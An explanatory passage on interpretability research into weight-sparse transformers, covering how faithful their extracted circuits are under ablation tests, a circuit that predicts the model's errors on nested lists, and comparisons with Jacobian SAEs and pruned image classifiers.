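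Fixing nodes at their averages is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test replaces each node outside the circuit with its value on other text. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass in early experiments and acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations.

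Using a circuit to predict a model's mistakes provides stronger evidence. One circuit determines whether to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A domain expert would need to reason in the same way to infer a classifier's bias from a gradient LASSO explanation.

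Jacobian SAEs and weight-sparse models both aim for circuits with few connections. A forum comment titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* makes this comparison and argues that zero weights guarantee sparse interactions, but that weight-sparse models take a lot of compute to train. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

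Removing weights from an already trained model does not seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines image classifiers after a standard pruning method had removed most of their weights. When circuits had to reproduce the models' predictions equally well, those in the pruned models contained a slightly larger share of all nodes than those in the original, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. The pruned models kept far more of their weights than OpenAI's sparsest models, so the amount of sparsity could explain the different results. Alternatively, a network may need to learn under the constraint from early in training to organise its computation around few connections.
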